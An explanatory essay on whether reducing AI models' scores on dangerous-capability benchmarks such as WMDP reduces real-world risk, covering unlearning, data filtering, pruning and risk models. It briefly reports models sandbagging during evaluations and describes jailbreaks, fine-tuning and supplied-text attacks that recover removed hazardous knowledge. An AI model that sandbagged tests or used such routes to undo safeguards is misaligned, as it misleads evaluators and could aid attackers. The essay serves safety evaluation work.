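# Does Lowering an AI Model's Dangerous-Capability Scores Lower Real-World Risk?

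## What do these scores measure, and what is the risk they stand for?

A dangerous-capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions meant to show how well an AI model can do something that could help cause serious harm, such as growing a virus or breaking into a computer network. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, run these tests before they release a new model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, notes that companies and governments rely partly on the results when they make decisions about releases. Researchers can lower the scores by leaving chosen material out of the training data (data filtering), or by changing a finished model so that it loses a chosen body of knowledge and keeps the rest (unlearning).

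Suppose a developer announces that, after such treatment, its model's score on a test of virology skill fell from 60% to 40%. How much does that lower the real-world risk?

A drop from 60% to 40% cuts the score by a third, but it may reflect a larger loss of knowledge. If each question offers four choices, blind guessing earns 25%. A model that knows the answers to about 47% of the questions and guesses at the rest will score 60%, and one that knows 20% will score 40%. On that reading, the model lost more than half of what it knew. Risk here means expected harm, which is how often people attempt attacks, times the chance that an attack succeeds, times the harm if it does, summed over kinds of attack. A test score includes none of these quantities, so neither fraction measures how much the risk changed.

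A dangerous-capability score is a proxy for real-world risk, which is hard or unsafe to measure directly. Researchers cannot, for example, stage biological attacks with and without a chatbot and compare the results. A closer proxy is uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than with a stated alternative, usually the internet alone. Uplift studies measure this by comparing people who have the model with people who do not. To choose which tasks to test, researchers need a threat model, which specifies who would cause harm, by what steps, with what resources, and where AI would help.

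### Two tests up close

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 3,668 four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that cost over $200,000 to develop. Academics and technical consultants first wrote threat models, then questions that an attacker might run into while carrying out an attack. The biology threat model starts with an idea, continues through a repeated cycle of designing, building, testing and learning, and ends with release. The cybersecurity questions cover gathering information about a target, finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it, breaking in and keeping control unnoticed. The chemistry steps are buying the ingredients, synthesis, purification, covert transport and use.

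A public list of the most dangerous questions would itself help attackers, so Li and colleagues aimed for knowledge above textbook biology and below an actual recipe. They looked for questions whose content is a precursor to the hazardous information, closely related to it or a component of it. For instance, published research on making existing pathogens more transmissible is a precursor to developing new viruses. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality, and the team dropped any that experts flagged as potentially sensitive. For biology and chemistry, two further experts checked each question for sensitivity. Outside lawyers helped assess the whole set against US export controls. The test has no questions on releasing a pandemic pathogen beyond those on historical bioweapons and bioterrorism.

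So WMDP measures knowledge that lies *next to* the dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues checked whether a model's scores on the two rise and fall together, using 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. They tested Zephyr-7B, a small language model, on the public and withheld questions before and after unlearning, and its accuracy on the two sets was similar both times. Its accuracy on the public biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, about six points above chance.

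This is decent evidence that the public questions can stand in for the withheld ones, but it is narrow. The check covers one small model and one unlearning method. Both sets of questions came from the same writing process and share a format, so the check shows that one kind of exam question predicts another. It doesn't show what a person could do in a laboratory. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge it would need to help an attacker, but that a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, since it may be unable to combine its knowledge into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. This is a slight problem for the developer in the example, whose model may not have been dangerous even when its score was high.

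The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. It is meant to measure tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to write down and that people mostly gain by doing. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that when SecureBio gave portions of the test to three dozen leading experts, they averaged 22%. In a separate study, biology novices working with language models scored 28%. Recent models working without humans scored between 55% and 61%, about the same as teams of top virologists.

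These scores have influenced developers' decisions to add safeguards, but they need careful interpretation. The experts who averaged 22% can presumably do virology. If models outscore them by more than thirty points and still could not do their jobs, the test measures only part of the skill and leaves out perhaps a large part. A written troubleshooting question also describes what went wrong, while a novice alone in a laboratory would have to notice the fault and describe it before asking a model about it.

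### From a score to harm

For the developer's announcement to mean that people are safer, all of the following have to hold.

1. *The score reflects the skill.* A model may have seen the test questions in training, or it may exploit shortcuts in the multiple-choice format, and then its score exceeds its ability. With a *lowered* score the worry runs the other way, because the model may still have the skill while the test fails to bring it out. Much depends on elicitation, the effort that testers make to draw out a model's best performance by prompting, tools or further training. According to Bengio and colleagues, outside parties have reportedly got more cyber capability out of some models, by building extra software around them, than pre-release testing had found. Experiments have also caught models underperforming during evaluations, a pattern that researchers call sandbagging.

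2. *The skill is available to a real user.* Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, filter what goes in and out, and close suspicious accounts. If those barriers already stopped every attacker, removing the skill behind them would change nothing. They do not stop everyone, and with an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, a user can strip many of them out. The user must also know what to ask and recognise a bad answer. The virology scores hint at how much gets lost here: novices with models reached 28%, while models alone reached 55% or more, although the models in the two comparisons may not have been the same ones.

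3. *The user does better with it than with a substitute.* A substitute is any other source of the same help, such as a search engine, a textbook, a skilled accomplice or a rival company's model. WMDP illustrates the problem neatly. Li and colleagues included topics on building pathogens that consist mainly of knowledge that "a low-skilled actor can readily obtain through routine online sources". The easy availability of that material is part of what made the questions safe to publish. It also means that an attacker whose chatbot no longer knows the material has lost some time and maybe little else.

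4. *The step it helps with limits the attack.* An attack is a sequence of steps, and the bottleneck is the one that most limits the chance that the whole succeeds. Help with a step that was already easy adds little. In biology, as Bengio and colleagues report, some experts argue that acquiring equipment, obtaining regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures still hold novices back. If those experts are right, a model that has forgotten some virology has forgotten something that was not the main obstacle. In cybersecurity the bottleneck may sit closer to what a model can supply. Li and colleagues put particular weight on finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits because this is often the hardest part, and for a valuable target it can take years. Yet once somebody packages an exploit into a ready-made tool, much less skilled attackers can use it, and for them the bottleneck has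 gone.

5. *Someone would attempt the attack.* If nobody with the motive turns to the model, its score makes no difference to harm in either direction. The number of attempts is not fixed, though. Li and colleagues suggest that AI help with the hard steps could lead more people to try. By the same reasoning a less capable model might discourage a few of them. It might also send them to a different weapon, which would cancel some of the gain.

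If any step in this sequence fails, high scores become weaker evidence of danger and falling scores become weaker evidence of safety. Someone who thinks knowledge was never the obstacle, and so doubts that a fall from 60% to 40% made the world safer, should also doubt that the original 60% was frightening. It is harder to justify treating high scores as proof of danger while dismissing low ones as meaningless, or the reverse. The two cases are not perfectly symmetrical, though, because a lack of knowledge can by itself stop an attack, but having the knowledge is not enough to carry one out.

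### Construct validity and the evaluation gap

Psychologists call the attribute behind a score a *construct*, and a test has construct validity if it measures the construct it claims to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the idea to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl and points out that users and policymakers care whether a system can do mathematics, rather than how it scores on any particular benchmark. The same is true of virology benchmarks, but testing directly whether a system can help someone make a dangerous virus would be unsafe.

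*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) separates two kinds of evidence for validity that matter here. Content validity is the extent to which the questions cover the whole skill, rather than only the part that is easy to test. WMDP deliberately falls short on this because its makers removed the most sensitive items. Criterion validity is the extent to which the score correlates with an outside measure of the skill, including later performance in the real world. Comparing WMDP with the 122 withheld questions is a start, but those are exam questions too, and the outside measure that would bear on risk is what people manage to do with the model.

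A total score can also combine several constructs. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined HarmBench, a benchmark of whether models refuse harmful requests, and found that a single underlying trait did not account for the models' answers, so the overall score did not isolate one tendency to refuse. WMDP may have a similar problem. Its biology questions range from the history of bioterrorism to protocols for reconstructing viruses. The total score would not show whether a ten-point drop came entirely from the history questions or entirely from the reconstruction questions, though the two drops probably would not matter equally.

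*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that benchmark scores depend on chains of proxies whose validity people assume without justifying. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) is more generous, arguing that a test can be useful for detecting the effect of a meaningful intervention even when it is unsuitable as a broad label of capability. Both can be true of the same test. For example, WMDP may be good at detecting that unlearning changed a model, even if nobody can tell from the score how dangerous the model is.

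Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Some of their evidence concerns tests that fail to measure the specific capability they are meant to measure. The cases more relevant here are those in which a model's behaviour changed but its scores barely did. In one study, researchers further trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores hardly differed from those of more reliable models. It is therefore at least possible that a score could fall without any reduction in harm, though the study does not show this and concerned ordinary errors, not weapons.

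People can also misjudge the gap in their own work. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of experienced programmers who believed AI tools were making them more productive, when the tools actually slowed them down by 19% on complex coding tasks. The study is a reason to be cautious about relying on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. The 19% figure is weak evidence about current tools, because the review covers research published before December 2025 and models have improved a good deal since.

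Test scores don't always err in the same direction, so one cannot simply discount them all. Tests tend to overstate how well models do everyday work, but for dangerous skills the direction is much less clear. Cyber tests can overstate a model's ability if it trained on the test material. They can also understate the real risk, because a model that gets stuck alone may have a human partner who could easily get past the obstacle. Bengio and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether biological and chemical tests overestimate or underestimate risk. One reason is that tests usually examine a single tool, whereas an attacker might combine several across a whole project.

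A study of whether AI helps people make a weapon could also breach national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, and publishing its results could help an attacker. Researchers therefore tend to use harmless stand-ins, such as synthesising a medicine or growing low-risk bacteria. The laboratory trial of 2025 came closest to measuring the harm itself, because novices worked on tasks relevant to producing a virus, but even there the virus they were given to assemble was benign.

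## What do methods that lower a score take away?

*Dissecting Language Models* (Pochinkov and Schoots, 2024) used coding as a stand-in for harmful skills. Researchers can remove coding from a model without handling anything dangerous, and excellent public data exists for it. Pochinkov and Schoots expected that a method able to remove coding could also remove a skill like manipulation. Their method, selective pruning, deletes parts of a trained model. The models they pruned are weak by today's standards, so the experiment is mostly of historical interest, but it is simple enough that readers can follow exactly how the score fell.

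### Cutting out coding

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes by repeatedly predicting the next token. The text passes through a stack of layers, each of which includes a feed-forward block with thousands of units called neurons. For every token, each neuron produces a number called its activation, which is usually close to zero. Pochinkov and Schoots assumed that a neuron carries information when its activation moves away from zero. Under that assumption, a neuron that is active on code but close to zero on ordinary prose is probably specific to code.

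Their procedure went like this.

1. They ran the model on two samples of text: code, which they wanted the model to forget, and general text with most of the code taken out, which they wanted it to retain.
2. For each neuron and each sample, they averaged the size of the activation, ignoring its sign. This average is the neuron's importance to that sample.
3. They divided the neuron's importance to code by its importance to general text, adding a small constant to the bottom of the fraction so that it could never be zero.
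4. They deleted the 2% of feed-forward neurons with the highest ratios by setting those neurons' weights to zero.
5. They measured everything again on the damaged model and repeated the process, for 50 rounds in all.

Suppose one neuron's average activation is 0.6 on code and 0.1 on general text, giving a ratio of 6. Another averages 0.9 on both, so its ratio is 1. The second neuron is more active on code than the first, but deleting it would probably harm performance on general text just as much as on code, so the method leaves it until later. Pochinkov and Schoots repeated the measurement every round because, when one part of a network is removed, a backup part often takes over its function.

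Fifty rounds of pruning at 2% each would remove every feed-forward neuron, so a developer would stop before then. In OPT-6.7B, a Meta model with 6.7 billion parameters, accuracy on general text had fallen by 5% when accuracy on code had fallen by about 35%, and by 20% when accuracy on code had fallen by about 80%. Coding accuracy therefore fell about seven times as much as general accuracy at first, but only about three times as much after that. Pruning also separated code from general text better than it separated Python from other programming languages, presumably because Python and its relatives share more neurons.

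"Accuracy" here means the share of tokens in existing text that the model predicts correctly. Pochinkov and Schoots did not test whether the pruned models could write a working program. Many tokens in a code file are easy to predict, such as closing brackets and variable names repeated from the line above, but one wrong token can break a program. If a program has 200 tokens that all have to be right, a model that gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, completes the program about 13% of the time. At 98%, it succeeds less than 2% of the time. A small loss in token accuracy could therefore mean a large loss in useful coding ability, or only a small one if most of the errors fell on comments and layout.

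Pochinkov and Schoots acknowledge that their pruning method needs a dataset that cleanly captures the skill, and that nobody has one for many harmful skills. They also leave open whether pruning removes knowledge of coding principles or only the ability to handle prompts that look like code. They suspect that pruning is more likely than other methods to remove a behaviour instead of hiding it. They could have tested this by retraining the pruned model and counting how many steps it needed to recover, but they didn't because of the expense.

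### Scrambling hazardous knowledge

The same uncertainty applies to work on hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues published a method called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) alongside WMDP. Without deleting anything, RMU retrains a few layers of the model so that hazardous text disrupts the model's internal processing.

First, one picks a fairly early layer and a random direction in the space of that layer's activations, and keeps the direction fixed. Training then pursues two goals at once. On hazardous text, it pushes the layer's activations towards a large multiple of the random direction. On harmless text, it holds the activations close to those of an untouched copy of the model. Written as the quantity that training tries to make small, this is:

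total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss is the average squared distance between the activations on hazardous text and the random target. The retain loss is the average squared distance between the new and original activations on harmless text, and α sets its weight. After training, hazardous text produces large, meaningless activations in the early layers, which the later layers can make little use of.

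The hazardous biology text came from the research papers behind the WMDP questions, and the cybersecurity text came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Li and colleagues did not train on the questions because they wanted a method that would generalise from a sample of the material. For harmless text they used Wikipedia articles. They also collected harmless biology and computing texts, but RMU worked worse when the harmless text resembled the hazardous text, because the model relearned the material it was supposed to lose.

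Because of this choice, RMU removed more knowledge than it targeted. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by only one or two points overall, and scores in college biology and computer science held up. But scores on MMLU's introductory virology and computer security questions dropped sharply.

Li and colleagues did not try to make a model unlearn chemistry. They consider the chemistry questions in WMDP useful for measuring hazard, but they were less certain that the benefit of unlearning chemistry would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities. The virology result gives some idea of what that damage might look like.

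### How large is a fall from 65% to 30%?

RMU brought scores close to the 25% that blind guessing earns, and near that floor the raw score understates how much has changed. A fall from 65% to 30% removes 35 points out of 65, or 54% of the raw score. But the model started 40 points above chance and ended 5 points above it, so it lost 35 of 40, or 88% of the part that could reflect knowledge. In general, the corrected fall is:

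(score before − score after) ÷ (score before − chance)

The table applies this to the three models on which Li and colleagues ran RMU.

| Model and subject | Before | After | Fall in raw score | Fall in the part above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, biology | 63.7% | 31.2% | 51% | 84% |
| Zephyr-7B, cybersecurity | 44.0% | 28.2% | 36% | 83% |
| Yi-34B, biology | 75.3% | 30.7% | 59% | 89% |
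| Yi-34B, cybersecurity | 49.7% | 29.0% | 42% | 84% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, biology | 74.8% | 34.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, cybersecurity | 52.0% | 30.8% | 41% | 79% |

RMU lowers raw scores much less on cybersecurity than on biology. Correcting for chance removes most of this difference, because the cybersecurity scores started closer to chance.

The corrected figure is less precise than it looks. The biology test has 1,273 questions, so luck can move a score of 30% by about two and a half points in either direction. The model in the 65% example might therefore be 2.5 to 7.5 points above chance, so the corrected fall could be anywhere from 81% to 94%. The formula also assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly among all four options. A model that can rule out two options will score 50% on those questions without knowing any of the answers.

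A larger problem is that 25% may be too low a baseline for a model that doesn't know the material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest option earns 46% on WMDP's biology questions. Three language models that saw the answer options without the questions scored between 50% and 55%. All three got the same 405 questions right, nearly a third of the biology set. Some of that success may come from knowing biology, which can help a model spot implausible options. But part of the score reflects test-taking skill, and a method could lower the score by damaging that skill.

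### Leaving the material out

O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data instead of using unlearning. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the others on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats.

A language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 papers on hazard-related biology to make a blocklist of 6,178 terms. The filter flagged any document with two or more of these terms. In a trial on labelled documents, this rule caught 98% of the hazard-related ones, but roughly half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The strong version of the filter discarded every flagged document, between 8% and 10% of the total. In the last stage of training, the weak version passed flagged documents to a small classifier, which let about half of them back in. The version of the filter that needed the most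 computation added less than 1% to the total computation.

On the full biology test, the unfiltered model scored 52.8%, the strongly filtered one 39.9% and the weakly filtered one 41.2%. The MMLU score fell from 44.9% to 43.2% with the strong filter and barely changed with the weak one. O'Brien and colleagues then removed the 405 guessable questions. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the strongly filtered model 34.7%, so strong filtering removed about 47% of the unfiltered model's score above chance.

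The researchers also ran a version in which the model didn't see the four answers together. They measured the probability it assigned to each answer separately and counted the most probable one as its choice. The unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the strongly filtered one 24.4%, which is about chance. So the same filter removed about half of the above-chance score when the model could compare the answers, and all of it when it couldn't. The second result is probably closer to the actual reduction in hazardous knowledge, since that format leaves less room for shortcuts, but the format is also harder for a model that does know the subject.

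An experiment by O'Brien and colleagues is good evidence that their filtered model lacked biology knowledge, rather than just practice at multiple-choice questions, which filtering might also have removed. They trained the filtered model and an unfiltered one on nearly 100,000 further documents of multiple-choice material. Each gained about two points, so the gap between them stayed about the same.

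O'Brien and colleagues also added deliberately false biology to the training data, hoping to lower the scores further, but the scores often rose. False statements can't teach true facts if they are written properly. They speculate that the extra text familiarised the models with biological language, which helped them exploit patterns in the questions. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, a score on this test can rise without the model learning anything that would help an attacker, and presumably it can fall for equally irrelevant reasons.

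#### Further training and supplied text

Filtering did best against further training, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do. According to O'Brien and colleagues, earlier safeguards of the kind that developers add to a finished model consistently failed within several hundred steps of further training, where a step is one update of the model's parameters. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Filtering also withstood harmless retraining better than circuit breaking, a relative of RMU that also diverts a model's activations on harmful text. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

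Ten thousand steps is not an enormous obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone with the computers and skill for 100 steps could run several thousand more at little extra cost. They think good training material may be scarcer, because assembling it takes money and expert help. They used papers that Li and colleagues had already gathered, but an attacker who wanted truly dangerous material would have to find or write it. They leave the question of how much this would slow an attacker to future work.

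Filtering was much less effective when the researchers gave the model the information it lacked. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read a passage and use it, which is what a chatbot with a search tool does. O'Brien and colleagues add that the model may offer little uplift in such cases, because a person with the same search tool could look the material up directly. That seems right for someone who knows what to search for and can understand the results, but a novice might not be able to do either.

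Circuit breaking had the opposite strengths. Further training undid it, but it stopped models from using the supplied passage because it disrupted how they processed the whole topic. Models with both treatments resisted a wider range of attacks than models with either one, but none resisted an attack that combined further training with a supplied passage.

All of this evidence comes from small, text-only models that were not competitive even with other open-weight models of their size. The researchers measured hazardous knowledge only with question sets derived from WMDP or similar to it. They also acknowledge that a better attack might succeed where the tested attacks failed.

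### Filtering single tokens

Discarding a whole document because of a few sentences also removes a lot of harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to show any dangerous capability, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, as a stand-in for removing harmful knowledge while keeping a useful related field.

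Rathi and Radford first used a classifier to mark each token in the training data as medical or not. The classifier used the words on both sides of the token, since "virus" may be a term from medicine or from computer security. They then tried two treatments. In the milder one, the model could read the medical tokens but wasn't trained to predict them. In the stricter one, they also replaced those tokens with a placeholder so the model couldn't read them.

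The trained models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. On questions from two medical examinations, the filtered models scored around chance. Their biology scores fell slightly, but their scores outside biology and medicine did not drop noticeably. When asked for free-form answers to common health questions, they produced sentences such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Another language model, acting as judge, gave their answers far lower marks for correctness than the unfiltered model's. Because the answers were free-form, this result does not depend on multiple-choice shortcuts.

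The largest filtered model needed about 7,000 times as much training computation as an unfiltered model would need to reach the same skill at predicting medical text. For document filtering, the figure was about 30 times. Both effects grew with model size, which is encouraging because the models people worry about are far larger. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend might reverse, because a very capable model could learn a skill from the few examples that slip past the filter or from a handful supplied in the prompt.

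They also compared filtering with RMU. Before any further training, the RMU model was substantially worse at medical text than the filtered ones, so RMU initially looked most effective. But its effect was the least durable when they trained every model on medical text until it matched the unfiltered baseline. At 1.8 billion parameters, the RMU model needed about one-thirteenth as many tokens to get there as the model from the stricter token filter.

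However, document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many tokens as RMU. O'Brien and colleagues report a much larger advantage for document filtering, more than tenfold over earlier safeguards. The experiments differ in subject, model size and the safeguards they compare, so the results don't contradict each other, but they do suggest that "ten times as robust" isn't a fixed property of filtering.

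### Gone, suppressed or declined

A score can fall because the model no longer has the knowledge, because something blocks it from using knowledge it still has, or because it declines to answer. All three can produce the same score on the same test, but an attacker would have to do something different next in each case.

One way to distinguish missing knowledge from suppressed knowledge is to measure how quickly performance recovers during retraining. When Rathi and Radford retrained their RMU model, its performance on medical text improved steeply almost at once, while the filtered models improved gradually. The filtered models seem to have been learning medicine for the first time, whereas the RMU model had probably kept much of its medical knowledge and only needed to regain access to it.

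In their 2024 paper *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger further trained models that had been through unlearning and found that most of the lost accuracy came back. In their experiments, at least, the methods had mostly hidden the information.

Li and colleagues had some evidence that RMU does remove knowledge. They trained simple classifiers to read the answers from the RMU model's internal activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. An automated jailbreak, a search for prompt text that gets past a model's safeguards, worked quickly on the original Yi-34B and failed on the unlearned version after seven hours. But they ran the jailbreak on just two prompts, and they concede that RMU, which changes only three layers, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". The results are compatible because information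 that a prompt or a simple classifier can't reach can still come back when somebody changes the model's parameters.

How much the difference between suppression and removal matters depends on who controls the model's parameters. A company that runs a model on its own servers can apply unlearning as the last step before release, so customers only use the suppressed version. Suppression may be nearly as good as removal in this situation, which is the one Li and colleagues had in mind. It is a much weaker protection for an open-weight model. Selective pruning is hard to classify as either suppression or removal. It deletes neurons, but without a retraining test nobody can tell whether the rest of the network still held enough to rebuild the skill.

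Refusal is the easiest of the three to misread, because its effect on a score depends on the scoring method. Li and colleagues scored WMDP by checking which of the letters A, B, C and D the model gave the highest probability as the next token. The model can't decline to answer under this method, so training it to refuse could leave its score high. If the test asked for a written answer and counted a refusal as wrong, the same model could score near zero with all of its knowledge intact.

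*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures knowledge, defence and harmfulness separately because each measure is misleading on its own. It tests knowledge with four-option questions weighted by difficulty, and defence with an automated attacker that presses the model over several turns of conversation. For harmfulness, it rates how usable the harmful content is when the model complies, alongside how often the model does not comply. A knowledge score overstates the danger of a model that knows hazardous facts but refuses to share them. A defence score understates the danger of a model that refuses nearly everything but gives usable instructions the few times it complies. A harmfulness rating covers only the harmful answers the model gives, so it means little without the rate at which the model gives them.

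Across twelve commercial models, the three measures were only weakly to moderately correlated. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in defence, and when strong defences failed, the content produced was no less usable. Over 41 months of releases, knowledge rose within every model family, while defence improved in only some. A buyer who looked only at refusals could easily have missed the rise in knowledge.

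Jin and colleagues also separate refusals by the model from blocking by the filters around it, which in the most extreme case silently dropped 78.6% of exchanges. Those filters are part of the service, so a copy of the model would not include them. The language model that rated the answers for harm scored them about 18 points higher on a 100-point scale than human experts did. Jin and colleagues therefore use the ratings to rank models, not to estimate absolute danger.

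The Safety Gap Toolkit, software for testing open-weight models, multiplies a model's compliance rate by its accuracy to estimate how often a person who asks for hazardous information gets it. For example, a model that scores 65% on four-option questions has an accuracy of about 53% after correction for chance, and one that scores 30% has an accuracy of about 7%. If the first model complies with a tenth of requests and the second with all of them, the estimates are about 5% and 7%, so the far more accurate model looks slightly safer. If somebody then removes the refusals, the first model's estimate rises to 53%, and the second's stays at 7%.

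## How much does risk fall when a score falls?

Suppose a developer really has removed a dangerous skill from its model, so the lower score is accurate. The effect on risk still depends on what the skill contributed to an attack. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected harm from each kind of attack, which they call a pathway, as:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

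They calculate this for every pathway with AI available, add up the results, and subtract the same sum for a world without AI to get the harm that AI adds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same formula, but splits the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes. A model can affect both, by drawing in new attackers and by letting each attacker work faster.

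Here is an invented example with two pathways. Without AI, criminals make 100 attempts a year on the first pathway, 10% succeed, and each success does $1 million in damage, so the expected harm is $10 million a year. AI raises the attempts to 120 and the success rate to 12%, which brings the expected harm to $14.4 million. The second pathway does $10 million in expected harm a year with or without AI. So AI adds $4.4 million a year, and the total expected harm from both pathways is $24.4 million.

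Suppose the developer weakens its model, and the success rate on the first pathway falls from 12% to 11%. Annual harm falls by $1.2 million, which is 27% of the harm that AI adds but only 5% of the total. Anyone who claims a percentage cut in risk should say which they mean. Even if the success rate went back to 10%, AI would still add $2 million in harm because of the 20 extra attempts.

Lowering a model's score on one test also has a limited effect on total risk when harm can come through several pathways. In Anterola and colleagues' illustrative cybercrime estimates, cutting a model's success rate in a simulated network break-in from 60% to 20% lowers the harm that AI adds by only 18%, because most of that harm comes from phishing, fraud and simple malware.

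### Chains and alternative routes

The middle number in the formula, the chance of success, usually covers several stages. If an attack needs every stage to succeed, its chance of success is the chance that the first stage succeeds, times the chance that the second succeeds given that the first did, and so on.

Anterola and colleagues give an example in which an attacker tries to take over a company's network. They assume reconnaissance always works and give the seven remaining stages success chances of 60%, 50%, 70%, 65%, 90%, 85% and 80%. Although no stage has less than a 50% chance, multiplying them gives the whole attack an 8.4% chance of success.

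Small errors in the estimated success rate of each stage also multiply. A frontier model completed a similar attack in six out of ten simulated runs, about seven times the rate given by multiplying the stage estimates. Seven stages that average 70% give an overall success rate of about 8%, while an average of 93% gives about 60%, so moderate errors at each stage are enough to explain the gap. Anterola and colleagues leave the disagreement unresolved. They took their stage figures from a ransomware scenario, where different stages are hard, and the simulation sets in advance how the attacker first gets in.

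Some stages have several routes, and any one of them is enough. An attacker might get into a network by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw. If the attacker can try both and the two are independent, the stage fails only when both routes fail:

chance of the stage = 1 − (1 − chance of route A) × (1 − chance of route B)

With a 40% chance of tricking an employee and a 30% chance of exploiting a flaw, the attacker gets in 58% of the time. If a weakened model halves the chance of exploiting a flaw to 15%, the attacker still gets in 49% of the time, a reduction of only about a sixth.

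Murray and colleagues separately consider attackers who can try only one route because trying it would expose the attack. Suppose exploiting the software flaw has a 50% chance of success with the model's help and 30% without it, while tricking an employee has a 40% chance. Without the model's help, a sensible attacker would switch to tricking an employee, and their chance of success would fall by 10 percentage points instead of 20.

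According to Anterola and colleagues, there is more than one way to obtain a biological agent and more than one way to deliver it. A calculation that assumes only one way to do each will make an attack look less likely than it is.

#### What a bottleneck does to the arithmetic

If a model doubles the chance that one stage of an attack succeeds, it doubles the chance that the whole attack succeeds, however unlikely the other stages are. Anterola and colleagues argue that even very large gains at the informational stages of a biological attack may not raise the overall chance substantially while the physical stages remain very unlikely to succeed. This is right in absolute terms, since doubling a one-in-a-million chance gives two in a million. But the risk has still doubled, and a treatment that removed the model's help would halve it.

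So a bottleneck elsewhere makes the amount of harm at stake small, at least while the bottleneck lasts, but it doesn't make the percentage reduction small. Anterola and colleagues warn that laboratory automation and biological design tools are already eroding the physical barriers. The bottleneck is also the stage with the most room for improvement. A 1% success rate could in principle rise a hundredfold, while a 90% success rate can rise by a ninth at most.

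### Four worked examples

When a measured score falls by a given percentage, risk can fall by a much smaller or much larger percentage. In the four invented examples below, the number of attacks and the harm per successful attack stay fixed, so total risk changes only with the chance of success.

| Example | What changes | Fall in the measured figure | Fall in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten retries | Success per try, from 50% to 35% | 30% | About 1% |
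| Twenty steps in a row | Reliability per step, from 95% to 85% | About 11% | 89% |
| One helped stage | Success at that stage, from 80% to 70% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| A threshold | Test score, from 60% to 40% | 33% | None |

#### Retries

Suppose an attacker needs one working piece of code, has ten independent tries, and can tell when the code works. If each try has a 50% chance of success, the chance that all ten fail is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%, so the attacker succeeds 99.9% of the time. If the weakened model lowers the chance per try to 35%, the attacker still succeeds 98.7% of the time. The main effect is a delay, since the average number of tries needed, if there were no limit, rises from two to just under three.

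Retries offset much of the drop only when the chance per try is high to begin with. If it fell from 1% to 0.7%, also a 30% drop, the chance of at least one success in ten tries would fall from 9.6% to 6.8%, a drop of 29%.

The attacker must also need only one success. A criminal who sends fraudulent emails to thousands of people, by contrast, profits from each victim. If the success rate per email drops by 30%, the number of victims also drops by 30% for any given number of emails.

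#### Long tasks

If a model working alone must get all 20 steps of a task right and can't correct mistakes, it finishes 36% of the time at 95% reliability per step (0.95^20) and about 4% of the time at 85%. Errors compound in the same way across tokens, so small losses in token accuracy were potentially serious for a pruned coding model.

Anterola and colleagues report results from a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which suggest that completion rates can change sharply. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps and completed the attack in none of its ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, averaged 22 steps and completed the attack in six of ten. If a treatment could bring a model from Mythos Preview's level back to that of Opus 4.6, its average progress would fall by about a quarter, and it might stop completing the attack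 altogether.

However, the average doesn't determine the completion rate. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also averaged 22 steps but completed only two of ten runs. With so few runs, two successes are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%, so the difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview may be luck.

Long tasks are much less fragile when the model can recover from errors. Suppose the model in the 20-step example notices every failed step and gets one more independent try at it. It then completes the whole task 95% of the time if its success rate per try is 95%, and 63% of the time if that rate is 85%. Risk falls by a third instead of 89%. A person who checks the model's work might supply this second try.

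#### One helped stage

In this example, the model helps with only one stage of an attack, which succeeds 80% of the time with the model and 60% without it. If the developer weakens the model so that the stage succeeds 70% of the time, the chance of the whole attack falls by 12.5%, because 70 is 12.5% less than 80 and the chances of the other stages stay the same. Removing all of the model's help lowers the stage's success rate to 60% and the chance of the whole attack by 25%.

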